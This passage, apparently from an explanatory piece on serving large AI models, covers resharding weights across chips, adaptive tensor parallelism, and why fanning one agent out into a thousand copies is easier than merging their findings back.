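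Going further means spreading the weights over more chips. If every chip already holds the full set, each one can keep only its share. Switching back takes longer because the chips have to copy the missing weights. An H100 that holds an eighth of a 70 GB model needs another 61 GB, which takes about 0.14 seconds to copy within a server or 1.2 seconds between servers. The software also has to rearrange the caches and prepare its sequence of operations for the new layout. Ordinary serving software often has to restart to change layouts, which can take minutes with a large model. Adaptive tensor parallelism, the method behind the earlier comparison of two and eight chips, changes the layout during a run so that the last few unfinished answers in a batch finish sooner.

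The hardware limits how far an operator can trade the number of copies for speed. An operator who wants to be able to run either many slow copies or a few very fast ones has to buy both HBM-based and SRAM-based chips in advance.

The work is harder to rearrange than the chips. One agent can become a thousand almost immediately, because all the new copies can start from its cache. There is no comparable way to merge a thousand agents back into one, because each has built up a different context. Every copy has to write a report of what it found, and one of them has to read all the reports. At 500 tokens each, a thousand reports total half a million tokens, more than three times the median context of a coding agent. The operator would therefore need more copies to condense the reports first, and each of those could leave out an important detail.
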